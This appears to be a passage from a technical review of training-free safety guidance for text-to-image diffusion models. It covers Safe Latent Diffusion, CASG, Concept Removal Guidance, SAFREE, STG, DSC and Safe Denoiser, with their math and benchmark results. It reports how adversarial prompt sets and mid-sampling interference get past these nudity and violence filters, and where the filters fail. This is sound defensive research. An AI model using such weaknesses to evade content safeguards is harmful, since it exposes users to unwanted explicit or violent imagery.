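The Weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but leaves severe injuries, and it may leave a nude in an oil painting. When the prompt would have produced nudity, Medium tends to produce a bikini, and the two strongest settings tend to produce something more like a dress. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the widely available implementation, uses Medium's values by default.

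Max works differently from the other three. Its threshold of 1.0 is far above the range of 0 to 0.03 that Schramowski and colleagues recommend. Estimates for two prompts rarely differ by as much as 1.0, so the switch is on nearly everywhere and the formula reduces to $\epsilon_\varnothing + \omega(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S)$, which is a plain negative prompt, plus momentum. They also observed that Max changes images about as much as a negative prompt does.

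### The I2P prompts and the original results

The SLD paper introduces I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts", to test the method. The prompts cover seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Up to 250 prompts were collected for each of 26 keywords from lexica.art, a public collection of images and prompts from Stable Diffusion users. The site's search matches a keyword to images rather than to the wording of prompts, so many of the prompts look innocent. An automatic text classifier rated only 1.5% of the 4,703 prompts left after removing duplicates as toxic, so a filter on bad words would miss nearly all of them.

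They generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two detectors flagged it. The first, Q16, was trained on photographs that people in the United States had rated from immoral to moral. They added the second, NudeNet, because those photographs included little nudity, and counted only its detections of exposed genitals.

| Safeguard | All I2P prompts | Sexual | Shocking | FID | SLD image rated equal or better |
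|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 35% | 52% | 14.43 | – |
| Negative prompt | 18% | 12% | 28% | – | – |
| SLD Weak | 29% | 23% | 41% | 15.81 | 63.7% |
| SLD Medium | 19% | 14% | 30% | 16.90 | 62.4% |
| SLD Strong | 13% | 9% | 20% | 18.28 | 63.1% |
| SLD Max | 9% | 6% | 13% | 18.76 | 63.6% |

SLD worked better than negative prompting at the Strong and Max settings, about as well at Medium, and clearly worse at Weak. Schramowski and colleagues' conclusion that negative prompting works less well than SLD therefore holds only for Strong and Max. Max otherwise resembles a negative prompt, so much of its lead probably comes from momentum, which can double the correction.

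The authors estimate that the detectors wrongly flag harmless images at a rate close to the 9% measured for Max. Most of the images still flagged at Max may therefore be acceptable, and the test could hardly distinguish Max from a perfect safeguard. The averages also obscure prompts that still often produce inappropriate images. Among 25 prompts drawn from I2P, the worst is expected to give 96% inappropriate images without a safeguard, 72% with Strong and 60% with Max, although false alarms inflate these maximums too.

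Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, found I2P's prompts not explicit enough for testing nudity filters and used a different collection for their main results. The prompts are better suited to SLD's original purpose, which was to stop a model from producing offensive images that the user had not plainly asked for.

FID worsened steadily as SLD's strength increased, while the CLIP results barely changed. Because FID often doesn't match people's preferences, the authors also paid online workers to compare images with and without SLD on 200 general prompts. At every setting, 62 to 64% of answers rated the SLD image as equal or better in quality, and 59 to 61% as equal or better in matching the prompt. The authors interpret this as a slight preference for SLD, but the percentages include answers of "I am indifferent", and workers preferred the original in more than a third of the quality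 comparisons. As the setting grew stronger, fewer answers were indifferent and more preferred SLD. The authors suspect that workers liked the more cheerful content, such as happy pets.

Later tests of image quality were less favorable. *Decoupled Safety Control* reported an FID of 36.5 with SLD and 25.0 without it, also on Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) chose Medium over Strong and Max for its main results because Medium had the best FID and CLIP scores.

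### Country names and nudity

Stable Diffusion can produce unsafe images even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. Schramowski and colleagues prompted it with the name of a country followed by "body", for 50 countries, and generated 100 images for each. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan over 75% did. The pattern came from the training data, where 90% of the 100 images closest to "japanese body" were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across countries.

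With SLD at Strong, the average fell to 9.25% and Japan's share to 12%. The gap had almost closed in absolute terms, but the countries that the model had sexualised most without SLD still tended to have the highest shares with it (the rank correlation was 0.52). Because SLD lowered the shares everywhere but left part of the bias in place, the SLD paper calls for repairing the dataset as well.

### Does the model know what is inappropriate?

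SLD can steer away only from what the base model has learned, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate material from training data.

*Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, tested the idea more widely, on more than 1.5 million images from 11 models. It applied the same kind of unsafe list through negative prompts and through Semantic Guidance, a close relative of SLD that adds a separate steering term. Steering helped in every model. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, Semantic Guidance lowered the share of inappropriate images from 38% to 12%. The relative reduction was smallest in Paella, a model of a different design, where the share fell from 55% to 27%.

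Their comparison with data filtering is less conclusive than they suggest. The training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 had been rigorously filtered for sexual content, yet the model still produced inappropriate images for 23% of the sexual prompts, compared with 29% for the unfiltered version 1.5. Semantic Guidance cut these rates to 4% and 5% respectively, so steering clearly reduced inappropriate images more than this filter did. But if steering depended on the model's exposure to sexual images, the filtered model should have been harder to steer, and it was not. SLD gave a similar result on version 2.0. Its Max setting cut the rate on sexual prompts from 29% to 5%, and combining filtering with SLD reduced nudity more than either did alone. A likely reason is that the filter left many sexual images in the training data. The developers also hadn't filtered the data used to train the text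 encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. A model with no usable concept of nudity would be a harder test for steering.

The text encoder matters a great deal. MultiFusion uses the same image network as Stable Diffusion 1.4 but has a stronger encoder, and Semantic Guidance brought its rate down to 4%, a third of the rate for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The image model's apparent ability to distinguish safe from unsafe content therefore depends partly on how well the text encoder encodes the list of unsafe words.

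Steering with the wrong words gives a sharper test of the premise. If the model had a general idea of "inappropriate", naming any kind of harm should help against the others. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, ran SLD on 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts, using the words for one harm category at a time, then for several together. The supplement to *When Safety Collides* repeats the experiment on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model built on a transformer. The table gives the share of harmful images:

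| Words SLD steers away from | Sexual prompts, SD 1.5 | Violent prompts, SD 1.5 | Sexual prompts, SD 3 | Violent prompts, SD 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% | 50.2% | 30.4% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% | 7.8% | 33.0% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% | 40.4% | 22.8% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% | 43.8% | 33.4% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% | 13.2% | 30.2% |
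| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% | 24.0% |

Naming the right harm worked very well in Stable Diffusion 1.5. On sexual prompts, naming other harms had almost no effect, so the model separated sexual content from those harms. On violent prompts, naming any category helped, perhaps because weapons and blood appear alongside hate and crime in the training images. The apparent rise from 67.2% to 72.4% when SLD steered away from hate is small for 500 prompts and might be due to chance. It did not recur on Stable Diffusion 3, though SAFREE, a safeguard that edits the prompt's representation, showed a similar rise.

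### When categories cancel

On sexual prompts, 48.8% of SLD's images were harmful when the safety list included all seven categories, compared with 3.2% when it included only the sexual category. Adding words to cover other harms removed most of the protection against this one.

Xiang and colleagues explain this by the geometry of the directions. Suppose the direction for sexual content is (1, 0) and the direction for hate is (−0.5, 0.87), 120 degrees away. Their average is (0.25, 0.43), which pushes only a quarter as far along the sexual direction as that direction would alone. SLD does not literally take an average, since the network reads all the words at once. But when Xiang and colleagues compared the full list's direction with each category's own at every step, the sexual direction was notably weak in the mixture on sexual prompts, and the degree of overlap changed from step to step.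 Their measure is equivalent to the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it shows that the full list points in a different direction, but not how strongly it pushes.

SLD's performance depends on the wording of its list as well as on geometry. On 3,443 prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a benchmark made for video generators, 25.2% of the images were still harmful when SLD used its usual list. Replacing the terms with synonyms reduced this to 14.8%. Categories that mean nearly the same thing should have nearly the same conflicts, so some of the weakness must come from how the text encoder handles the list's exact wording.

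The remedy in *When Safety Collides*, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), uses one category at a time. At every step the network makes a separate noise estimate $\epsilon_i$ for each of the seven categories. The sampler then computes how closely each category's direction agrees with the direction of the user's prompt,

$$\cos\theta_i = \frac{(\epsilon_i - \epsilon_\varnothing)\cdot(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing)}{\lVert \epsilon_i - \epsilon_\varnothing\rVert\,\lVert \epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing\rVert}$$

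and runs SLD with the words of the highest-scoring category only. The choice can change as the image develops.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with SLD at its Max setting, CASG reduced the share of harmful images on T2VSafetyBench from 25.2% to 9.8%. On I2P, where SLD already did well, the share fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. FID and CLIP score hardly changed. With the synonym list, however, the gain on T2VSafetyBench shrank from 15.4 percentage points to 4.2, so a better-worded list would have achieved much of the improvement without slowing generation. CASG takes 10.3 seconds per image, compared with 4.0 for SLD, because it makes extra predictions.

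An alternative that takes less compute is to have a language model label the prompt once and give SLD the matching words. With GPT-4o as the labeller, 12.3% of images on T2VSafetyBench were still harmful, close to CASG's rate. On Unsafe Diffusion, a set of 904 prompts from users, 20.1% were harmful, compared with 15.7% for plain SLD and 9.8% for CASG. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o mislabelling ambiguous prompts and to the label staying fixed during sampling.

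CASG can correct for only one category at each step, so an image that is both sexual and violent gets, at best, corrections that alternate between the two. It also always picks a category, even for a harmless prompt such as a bowl of fruit. It relies on SLD's threshold to limit unnecessary changes to the image, but the threshold does very little at the Max setting.

### Newer models

The categories conflicted less in Stable Diffusion 3, so using the full list weakened the steering less than it had in Stable Diffusion 1.5. On violent prompts, steering away from all seven categories left 24.0% harmful images, compared with 22.8% for the violence words alone. But steering away from the violence words was much less effective than in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it left only 6.2%.

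Some later models do not supply the predictions SLD needs. FLUX.1-dev takes the guidance weight as an input and returns one estimate with guidance already included. *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (2025) notes that the model has no explicit unconditional branch. SLD therefore has no clean $\epsilon_\varnothing$ for its subtractions. Fast models, trained to make an image in one to four steps, usually have guidance built into their weights too. They would also finish before SLD's warm-up of 7, 10 or 15 steps ended.

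Ziv and Sharif found another obstacle in these fast models while studying methods that erase concepts by fine-tuning. The difference between the predictions with and without a concept is larger than in the slower original model and points in a different direction. SLD also uses this difference, but they did not test SLD. The fast models need a safeguard more, however. On a set of 1,000 explicit prompts, NudeNet flagged 32% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and 24% from the slower model it came from.

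Other current models still use ordinary classifier-free guidance, and SLD could in principle run on them unchanged. *Revisiting Classifier-Free Guidance Methods in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) found that guidance considerably improved results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and on the base version of FLUX.2 klein, a small open model. Refinements of guidance that had helped older models gave no consistent gain on these two models. Those refinements aim to improve image quality, not safety, but the result is a reason to retune SLD's thresholds and scales before relying on them in a new model. Hugging Face has marked its SLD implementation as deprecated and no longer tests it.

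## Concept Removal Guidance: correcting only when the unwanted concept appears

A negative prompt with a fixed weight pushes at every step, whether or not the unwanted concept is appearing. Koulischer and colleagues point out that it also pushes hardest in the wrong places. Take the earlier one-dimensional example, where the model's distribution has mean 0 and variance 1 and the unwanted concept has mean 0 and variance 1/2. The concept's score minus the model's is $-2x + x = -x$. Subtracting this pushes a sample outwards with strength $|x|$, so a sample at 5, where the concept is practically absent, gets five times the push of a sample at 1. (They caution that images, which have many dimensions, need not fail this badly.)

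Raising a fixed weight catches more harmful images but damages more harmless ones, and Safe Latent Diffusion's threshold is a crude remedy. Concept Removal Guidance (CRG) instead scores how strongly the unwanted concept is present in the whole image at each step. If the score exceeds a threshold, the sampler applies a correction proportional to the excess.

### Scoring presence from the model's own predictions

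By Bayes' rule, the evidence that a finished image $x_0$ provides for an unwanted text $c_-$ is

$$\log p(c_- \mid x_0) - \log p(c_-) = \log p(x_0 \mid c_-) - \log p(x_0)$$

A diffusion model outputs neither probability on the right, but its noise estimates carry the same information. Averaged over images that the model would make for the user's prompt, the right-hand side is a difference between two KL divergences, which measure how far one distribution is from another. It is the divergence of the prompt's images from the model's images in general, minus their divergence from images of the unwanted text. Each divergence is in turn a weighted sum of squared gaps between noise estimates, so a single timestep contributes

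$$S_t = \lVert \epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_c - \epsilon_- \rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon_c$, $\epsilon_\varnothing$ and $\epsilon_-$ are the estimates for the user's prompt, the empty prompt and the unwanted text. $S_t$ is positive when the prompt's estimate is closer to that of the unwanted text than to that of the empty prompt.

The presence score combines the current step with the steps already taken:

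$$P_t = \frac{k}{2}\, S_t + \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t' > t} \kappa_{t'} S_{t'}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $\kappa_{t'}$ comes from the noise schedule. For past steps, $S_{t'}$ uses the corrected estimate that the sampler applied in place of $\epsilon_c$.

The term with $k$ is a look-ahead to the finished image. Each noise estimate implies a clean image, which CRG treats as the centre of a bell curve of possible outcomes before comparing the three curves. The squared distance between two clean images is the squared distance between their noise estimates times $\sigma_t^2/\alpha_t^2$. CRG sets the variance of the curves to $\sigma_t^2/(k\,\alpha_t^2)$, so the schedule cancels, leaving the squared distance between the noise estimates times $k/2$. In effect, the look-ahead gives the current step's comparison a larger weight, so it needs no classifier or extra network call.

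$P_t$ is not a calibrated probability, because its derivation assumes a perfectly trained model and replaces an average over many noisy versions with the one run in progress. *Concept Removal Guidance* reports a strong positive correlation between the score accumulated over a whole run and NudeNet's nudity probability for the resulting image. The score measures the presence of the concept the developer describes in text, which may not match what is harmful.

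### The smallest correction that meets the threshold

When $P_t$ is above a threshold $\tau$, CRG looks for the noise estimate closest to $\epsilon_c$ that would bring the score down to $\tau$. The score is linear in the estimate being corrected, so the answer has a closed form. With $\Delta = \epsilon_- - \epsilon_\varnothing$,

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_c - \lambda_0\, \omega\, \Delta, \qquad \omega = \frac{\max(0,\; P_t - \tau)}{k\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}$$

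At $\lambda_0 = 1$ this is the smallest sufficient change. The direction is that of an ordinary negative prompt, and only the weight differs.

Return to the pixel whose noise estimates are 0.5 with an empty prompt, 0.3 with the user's prompt and 0.4 with the unwanted text. Set $k = 16$ and $\tau = 0.08$, and ignore past steps. Then $S_t = 0.04 - 0.01 = 0.03$ and the score is 8 × 0.03 = 0.24. The weight is 0.16/(16 × 0.01) = 1, which moves the estimate from 0.3 to 0.4 and the score to exactly 0.08. Now suppose that the unwanted text gives 0.7 instead, so that it pulls the opposite way from the prompt:

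| | Unwanted text gives 0.4 | Unwanted text gives 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Presence score | 0.24 | −0.96 |
| Estimate with a fixed weight of 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Estimate with CRG, $\lambda_0 = 1$ | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Estimate with CRG, $\lambda_0 = 1.8$ | 0.48 | 0.30 |

In the second case, the fixed weight alters a pixel that was already moving away from the concept, while CRG leaves it unchanged. A real sampler makes this decision once for the whole latent rather than for each pixel.

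The last row uses 1.8, the published setting for Stable Diffusion 1.4. At this setting the correction overshoots, and the score ends at −0.048, well below the threshold. The method as tested therefore makes a larger correction than the minimal one in its derivation.

### Results on three models

*Concept Removal Guidance* tests the method against nudity on several sets of adversarial prompts, using NudeNet to detect it at the usual cut-off of 0.6. It calculates FID between the protected and unprotected models' images for the same 1,000 harmless captions, so the score measures how much a safeguard changes harmless images rather than their quality.

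| Model | Safeguard | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | – |
| | Fixed negative prompt | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 51.7 |
| | CRG | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 36.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | None | 74.8% | 49.3% | 44.0% | – |
| | Fixed negative prompt | 20.5% | 14.1% | 6.4% | 44.8 |
| | CRG | 6.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% | 44.8 |
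| Stable Diffusion 3 | None | 67.5% | 54.2% | 48.6% | – |
| | Fixed negative prompt | 13.9% | 20.4% | 9.0% | 35.8 |
| | CRG | 6.0% | 8.5% | 2.4% | 35.5 |

CRG blocked more attacks than the fixed weight on every model. However, the evidence that it spares harmless images comes only from Stable Diffusion 1.4. On the two newer models, it changed them about as much as a fixed negative prompt did. For Stable Diffusion 3, the paper sets the threshold to zero, so correction begins as soon as the score leans at all towards the unwanted text.

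The choice of unwanted terms also helped. The authors picked their seven by measuring which terms scored highest on images from P4D and MMA-Diffusion, two of the sets they then used for testing. With eight terms from the chatbot Grok instead, the attack success rate rose from 16.4% to 27.1% on MMA-Diffusion and from 2.6% to 5.3% on P4D. A fixed negative prompt with Grok's terms still did much worse, at 42.3% and 33.1%.

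Violence was harder to remove than nudity. On three sets of violent prompts, CRG left 25 to 30% of images that Q16 flagged, compared with 63 to 76% for a fixed negative prompt. The result was clearer for artistic style. Thirty people identified Van Gogh's style in 84% of the relevant images without a safeguard and in 26% with CRG, while their accuracy on four other painters stayed at about 80%.

CRG can handle two concepts by scoring and correcting for each in turn. This keeps the concepts from cancelling each other, a problem that weakens Safe Latent Diffusion's long list. When CRG corrected for both nudity and violence, 20.5% of MMA-Diffusion images were still unsafe, and violence fell slightly further than with the violence terms alone. FID rose to 43.2. Generating one image took 3.2 seconds without a safeguard, 4.8 with one concept and 6.4 with two. A fixed negative prompt adds no time.

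### What the three settings do

Lowering the threshold $\tau$ improves safety but worsens image fidelity. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, reducing it from 45 to 0 cut the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion from 21.4% to 7.9% but raised FID from 31.2 to 52.1. A fixed negative prompt has an equally high FID, so most of the benefit to harmless images comes from having a threshold above zero.

The strength $\lambda_0$ matters even more for safety. Raising it from 1.4 to 1.8 lowered the rate on MMA-Diffusion from 41.7% to 16.4%, and raising it to 2.2 lowered the rate to 8.3%, so much of the protection comes from overshooting. FID rose only from 32.5 to 40.4 over this range, presumably because few harmless images cross the threshold.

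Raising $k$ from 2 to 16 lowered the rate from 39.0% to 16.4%, and raising it further to 64 changed little. *Concept Removal Guidance* takes this as evidence for the look-ahead. However, the experiment kept $\tau/k$ constant, so increasing $k$ changed the formula for $\omega$ only by giving past steps less weight. The result could equally mean that the record of past steps is of little use and that nearly all of the method's effect comes from the current comparison.

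### Other ways to detect the concept

Dynamic Negative Guidance, the method of Koulischer and colleagues, estimates the probability $\pi$ that the image belongs to the unwanted concept and uses the weight $\pi/(1-\pi)$, the same as in the exact formula for negation. It starts from a prior guess and updates it after every step. Let $\mu_\varnothing$ and $\mu_-$ be the next states that the model expects without the concept and with it, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise added in the step. Then

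$$\log \pi_{t-1} = \log \pi_t + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\varnothing \rVert^2 - \lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_- \rVert^2\right)$$

If the actual next state is closer to what the unwanted concept predicts, $\pi$ rises. The method worked well at removing one class from a model of handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. At high levels of safety, it preserved the other classes better than a fixed weight or Safe Latent Diffusion did. The original test on text used only five prompts, such as "English breakfast" with the negative prompt "egg". It showed that the weight falls to zero when the negative prompt is irrelevant, but did not measure whether the method removed unwanted items such as the eggs.

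"Not an egg" is harder to define for a text-to-image model than "not a truck" is among ten classes. When the CRG paper reimplemented Dynamic Negative Guidance for nudity, $\pi$ seldom came near 1 and the weight stayed close to zero, which required multiplying the evidence by a larger factor, called the temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion from 72.8% to 7.9%, but changed harmless images more. At 1.5, the value used in the paper's main comparison, Dynamic Negative Guidance had a slightly lower attack success rate than CRG on that set, 13.9% against 16.4%. But it changed harmless images much more, with an FID of 56.0 against 36.1, and they often came out blurred or oversaturated.

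A safeguard can also look for the concept in the prompt. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) edits the prompt's embedding, the list of vectors that the text encoder produces from the prompt's tokens (words or parts of words). The embeddings of the unsafe terms span a subspace. SAFREE removes one token at a time and measures how far the rest of the prompt lies from this subspace. A token counts as unsafe if the distance after removing it is more than 1% greater than the average distance after removing each of the other tokens. SAFREE then projects that token's vector out of the unsafe subspace, while keeping it within the span of the prompt's own vectors so that the sentence remains coherent. With the published formula and setting, the sampler uses the filtered prompt for five to nine steps, depending on how much the filter changed it. Another component damps some of the coarse features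 in the image.

SAFREE cut the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion from 95.7% to 58.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and from 52.8% to 16.5% on Stable Diffusion 3. On the video generator CogVideoX, it cut the share of unsafe results for sexual prompts from 76% to 30%. But the filter runs before there is any image, so it cannot respond if the sampler produces nudity from a prompt whose tokens all look harmless.

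External detectors do examine the image. Safe Text Embedding Guidance (STG) passes the predicted clean image to a safety model, which is NudeNet for nudity and CLIP for violence. It then computes how a small change to the prompt's embedding $c$ would alter the safety score $g$, and moves the embedding in the direction that raises it:

$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\, \nabla_c\, g(\hat{x}_0)$$

In a two-dimensional test with a safety function that ranked points correctly but had the wrong shape, moving the noisy image pulled samples further from the right distribution than moving the condition did. STG needs only a predicted clean image, so it also runs on models that lack the separate predictions negative guidance relies on. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that violent images fell from 89% to 30% on FLUX and from 98% to 20% on a fast few-step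 model, at the strictest of three settings. The gradient has to pass back through the diffusion network, which raised memory use from 8 to 45 gigabytes, or 23 at half precision. The main nudity tests use NudeNet both to guide generation and to evaluate the images, so the paper also reports results from another classifier.

Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025), in *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, avoid the memory cost by adjusting the predicted clean image only when its CLIP similarity to a harmful description exceeds 0.23. On I2P prompts, the share of images with detected nudity fell from 15.9% to 5.3%. One variant, which used the concept list from Stable Diffusion's own filter, reduced nudity but raised Q16's detections of inappropriate content from 30.8% to 35.9%. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues suspect that lower image quality made the pictures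 more disturbing.

The last approach is to learn when to intervene. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) train a small network to set the strength of the correction. Every few steps, the network takes summary statistics of the latent and a safety probe's score, and outputs a strength between 0 and 1. The sampler multiplies this strength by an unsafe direction that includes only the latent values that the user's prompt and the unsafe text push in the same direction. During training, the network gains reward when the probe's score falls and when the final image is safe, attractive and faithful to the prompt, and loses reward for strong interventions. The diffusion model stays fixed.

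With the controller, 21% of the images Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from ordinary I2P prompts were inappropriate, the same as with SAFREE. On adversarial versions of the prompts, the rate was 17% with the controller and 20% with SAFREE. The controller's advantage was larger when an attacker interfered partway through sampling. In those tests, 28 to 48% of images were inappropriate, compared with 51 to 61% for Safe Latent Diffusion's Max setting. Someone with that much access to the sampler could presumably remove the controller as well.

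### Which figures are comparable

Most of these results come from different tests. Han and Lee use their own adversarial versions of I2P prompts and count an image as inappropriate by a mixture of two detectors. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues use NudeNet with a cut-off of 0.2, and STG's authors count any nudity label at all. A direct comparison of several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes from the CRG authors, who ran them with the same sampler, prompts and detector:

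| Safeguard | Where it looks for the concept | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | Prompt embedding | 52.9% | 27.5% | 61.1% | 55.8 |
| STG | Predicted image, by a detector | 33.1% | 31.7% | 58.4% | 65.4 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | Steps taken so far | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 56.0 |
| CRG | Model's current predictions | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 36.1 |

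Even here the conditions favour CRG somewhat. SAFREE ran with its original word list, and its rate on P4D dropped to 42.3% when it used CRG's words. Yoon and colleagues had measured 38.4% for SAFREE on a set of the same name, and an FID of 36.4, compared with 55.8 in the CRG paper. Such large gaps between measurements of the same method are a reason to distrust small differences between methods.

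### When harmful and harmless content overlap

All of these methods can go wrong when the unwanted concept shares features with something the user may legitimately want, such as a human body in a swimsuit advertisement. *Decoupled Safety Control* attributes the problem to using the same unsafe text to define what to avoid, detect whether it is present, supply the direction to subtract and determine how long to keep subtracting. The method, DSC, is added to an existing safeguard and takes over the later steps.

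At each step DSC considers a strong correction and a milder one designed to preserve the prompt. For each, it computes how well the correction's direction $g$ matches the evidence of unsafe content, and how much it overlaps with the direction $h$ that preserves the harmless part of the prompt:

$$\eta = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert}\right)$$

DSC rules out corrections that overlap too much or have too little support from its other checks. It then applies the remaining correction that best matches the unsafe evidence, at a strength that varies with the same measurements. If no correction remains, the underlying safeguard acts alone.

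DSC reduced the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion from 88.1% to 16.9% when added to Safe Latent Diffusion, and from 60.1% to 16.7% when added to SAFREE. These figures can be roughly compared with CRG's 16.4%, because both papers use Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same type of sampler with 50 steps and the same NudeNet cut-off, and their results for SAFREE alone differ by only one percentage point. Their FIDs cannot be compared, because CRG uses the unprotected model's images as the reference, whereas that model itself scores 25.0 in DSC's tests.

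Replacing any one of DSC's five stages with SAFREE's default behaviour raised the rate from 16.7% to between 39% and 49%, so the stages seem to depend on one another. The extra computation took only 0.16 seconds per image. With SAFREE, FID improved from 25.3 to 21.0, but the CLIP score fell from 31.0 to 30.4, so the images followed their prompts slightly less closely.

These harmless prompts were everyday COCO captions, few of which come close to nudity, so they barely test the overlapping cases that motivated DSC. In those cases, if every available correction overlaps too much with the harmless part of the prompt, DSC's selection rule leaves the user with only the original safeguard, including the weaknesses DSC was meant to repair.

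## Safe Denoiser: steering away from example images

Safe Denoiser, the method of Kim and colleagues, steers a sampler away from a negation set, which holds a handful to a few thousand images of the kind the model should not produce. A text description can steer the sampler away only from content that somebody thought to describe, so example images help when neither the prompt nor a word list reveals the problem. For example, given a prompt for Barbie as the face of the world's most famous paintings, Stable Diffusion 1.4 copies the style of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which is not mentioned in the prompt. With four versions of the painting as the negation set, the images still showed Barbie but no longer had Munch's style, though this was a demonstration on one prompt.

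### Taking the unsafe images out of the average

The method starts from an exact formula. Suppose every image in the data is either safe or unsafe. The ideal denoiser $D(x_t)$ returns the average of all clean images, each weighted by the probability that the noisy state $x_t$ came from it. Let $\pi$ be the total weight on the unsafe images, which is the probability that $x_t$ came from an unsafe one. The average then splits into two parts:

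$$D(x_t) = (1-\pi)\, D_{\text{safe}}(x_t) + \pi\, D_{\text{unsafe}}(x_t)$$

Here $D_{\text{safe}}$ averages over the safe images only and $D_{\text{unsafe}}$ over the unsafe ones. Solving for the safe part gives the theorem:

$$D_{\text{safe}} = D + \beta^*\,(D - D_{\text{unsafe}}), \qquad \beta^* = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{Z_{\text{unsafe}}\; p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_t)}{Z_{\text{safe}}\; p_{\text{safe}}(x_t)}$$

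The weight $\beta^*$ is the odds that the noisy state $x_t$ came from unsafe data. On the far right, $Z_{\text{safe}}$ and $Z_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the shares of safe and unsafe images in the data, and the two densities describe how likely each group is to produce $x_t$ after noise is added. LogDiff's exact negation and Dynamic Negative Guidance use the same odds.

For a small example, put 90% of the data at +1, which is safe, and 10% at −1, which is unsafe. A noisy state of 0 is equally far from both, so it carries no evidence either way. Then $\pi$ is 0.1 and the weight is 1/9. The ordinary denoiser returns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the unsafe denoiser returns −1, and the formula gives

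$$0.8 + \tfrac19\,(0.8 + 1) = 1$$

which is exactly the safe point. It gives +1 at every other state too, because the weight grows as the state moves towards −1.

The formula is correct at every noise level, so it avoids the error that comes from adding the scores of separately noised distributions. With perfect denoisers and no prompt, a sampler that used it at every step would draw only from the safe data, in the original proportions. In a two-dimensional test, Kim and colleagues found that using half the exact weight let samples into the unsafe region, while doubling the weight also kept samples out of nearby safe areas.

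### Where the guarantee is lost

The practical algorithm does the following at each step:

1. Get the ordinary estimate $D$ by running the diffusion model with an empty prompt.
2. Measure how close the noisy state is to each image in the negation set, and average those images with the closest counting most. This stands in for $D_{\text{unsafe}}$.
3. Average the closeness scores and multiply by a constant $\eta$. This stands in for $\beta^*$. If the result is below a threshold, set it to zero.
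4. Put the corrected estimate where the empty-prompt estimate would go in the guidance formula, then continue as usual.

The first step is approximate because a trained network is not the ideal denoiser. The second step adds a larger error by using a few hundred images to represent all unsafe data. For nudity, Kim and colleagues used 515 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated from I2P prompts and to which NudeNet had given a nudity probability above 0.6. The examples therefore came from the model being tested, and Kim and colleagues evaluated the results with the same detector and cut-off. An unsafe image unlike any of the 515 gets little correction. The closeness measure is a bell curve. They tuned its width separately for each safeguard they combined it with, so the width does not follow the noise schedule, although the theorem requires it to.

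The constant $\eta$ replaces the safe half of the odds. Computing that half would mean comparing the noisy state with every safe training image, of which there are billions, at every step. Kim and colleagues argue that the unsafe half captures the overall trend, since both it and the true weight rise as a state becomes more likely to be unsafe. But they do not rise at the same rate. The table returns to the two-point example, with $\alpha_t = 0.8$ and $\sigma_t = 0.6$, and picks the constant that gives the right answer at state 0:

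| Noisy state | Ordinary estimate | Exact weight | Exact result | Weight with a constant | Result with a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.012 | 1 | 0.026 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.111 | 1 | 0.111 | 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.01 | 1.03 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| −1 | −0.81 | 9.46 | 1 | 0.26 | −0.76 |

Odds have no upper limit, but a state's closeness to an example does. The correction therefore falls furthest short in the most clearly unsafe states. A larger constant would help there but do more damage to safe states.

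The threshold and a time window that limits the method to early, noisy steps switch off corrections that the theorem requires, but both improved results in practice. The attack success rate was lowest at an intermediate threshold and higher when the correction was always on, which is consistent with a rough correction doing harm where little correction is needed.

The prompt causes a further problem. The theorem describes a model running without a prompt, but the algorithm adds the usual guidance term afterwards:

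$$\hat x_0 = D_{\text{safe}} + \omega\,[D(x_t, c) - D(x_t)]$$

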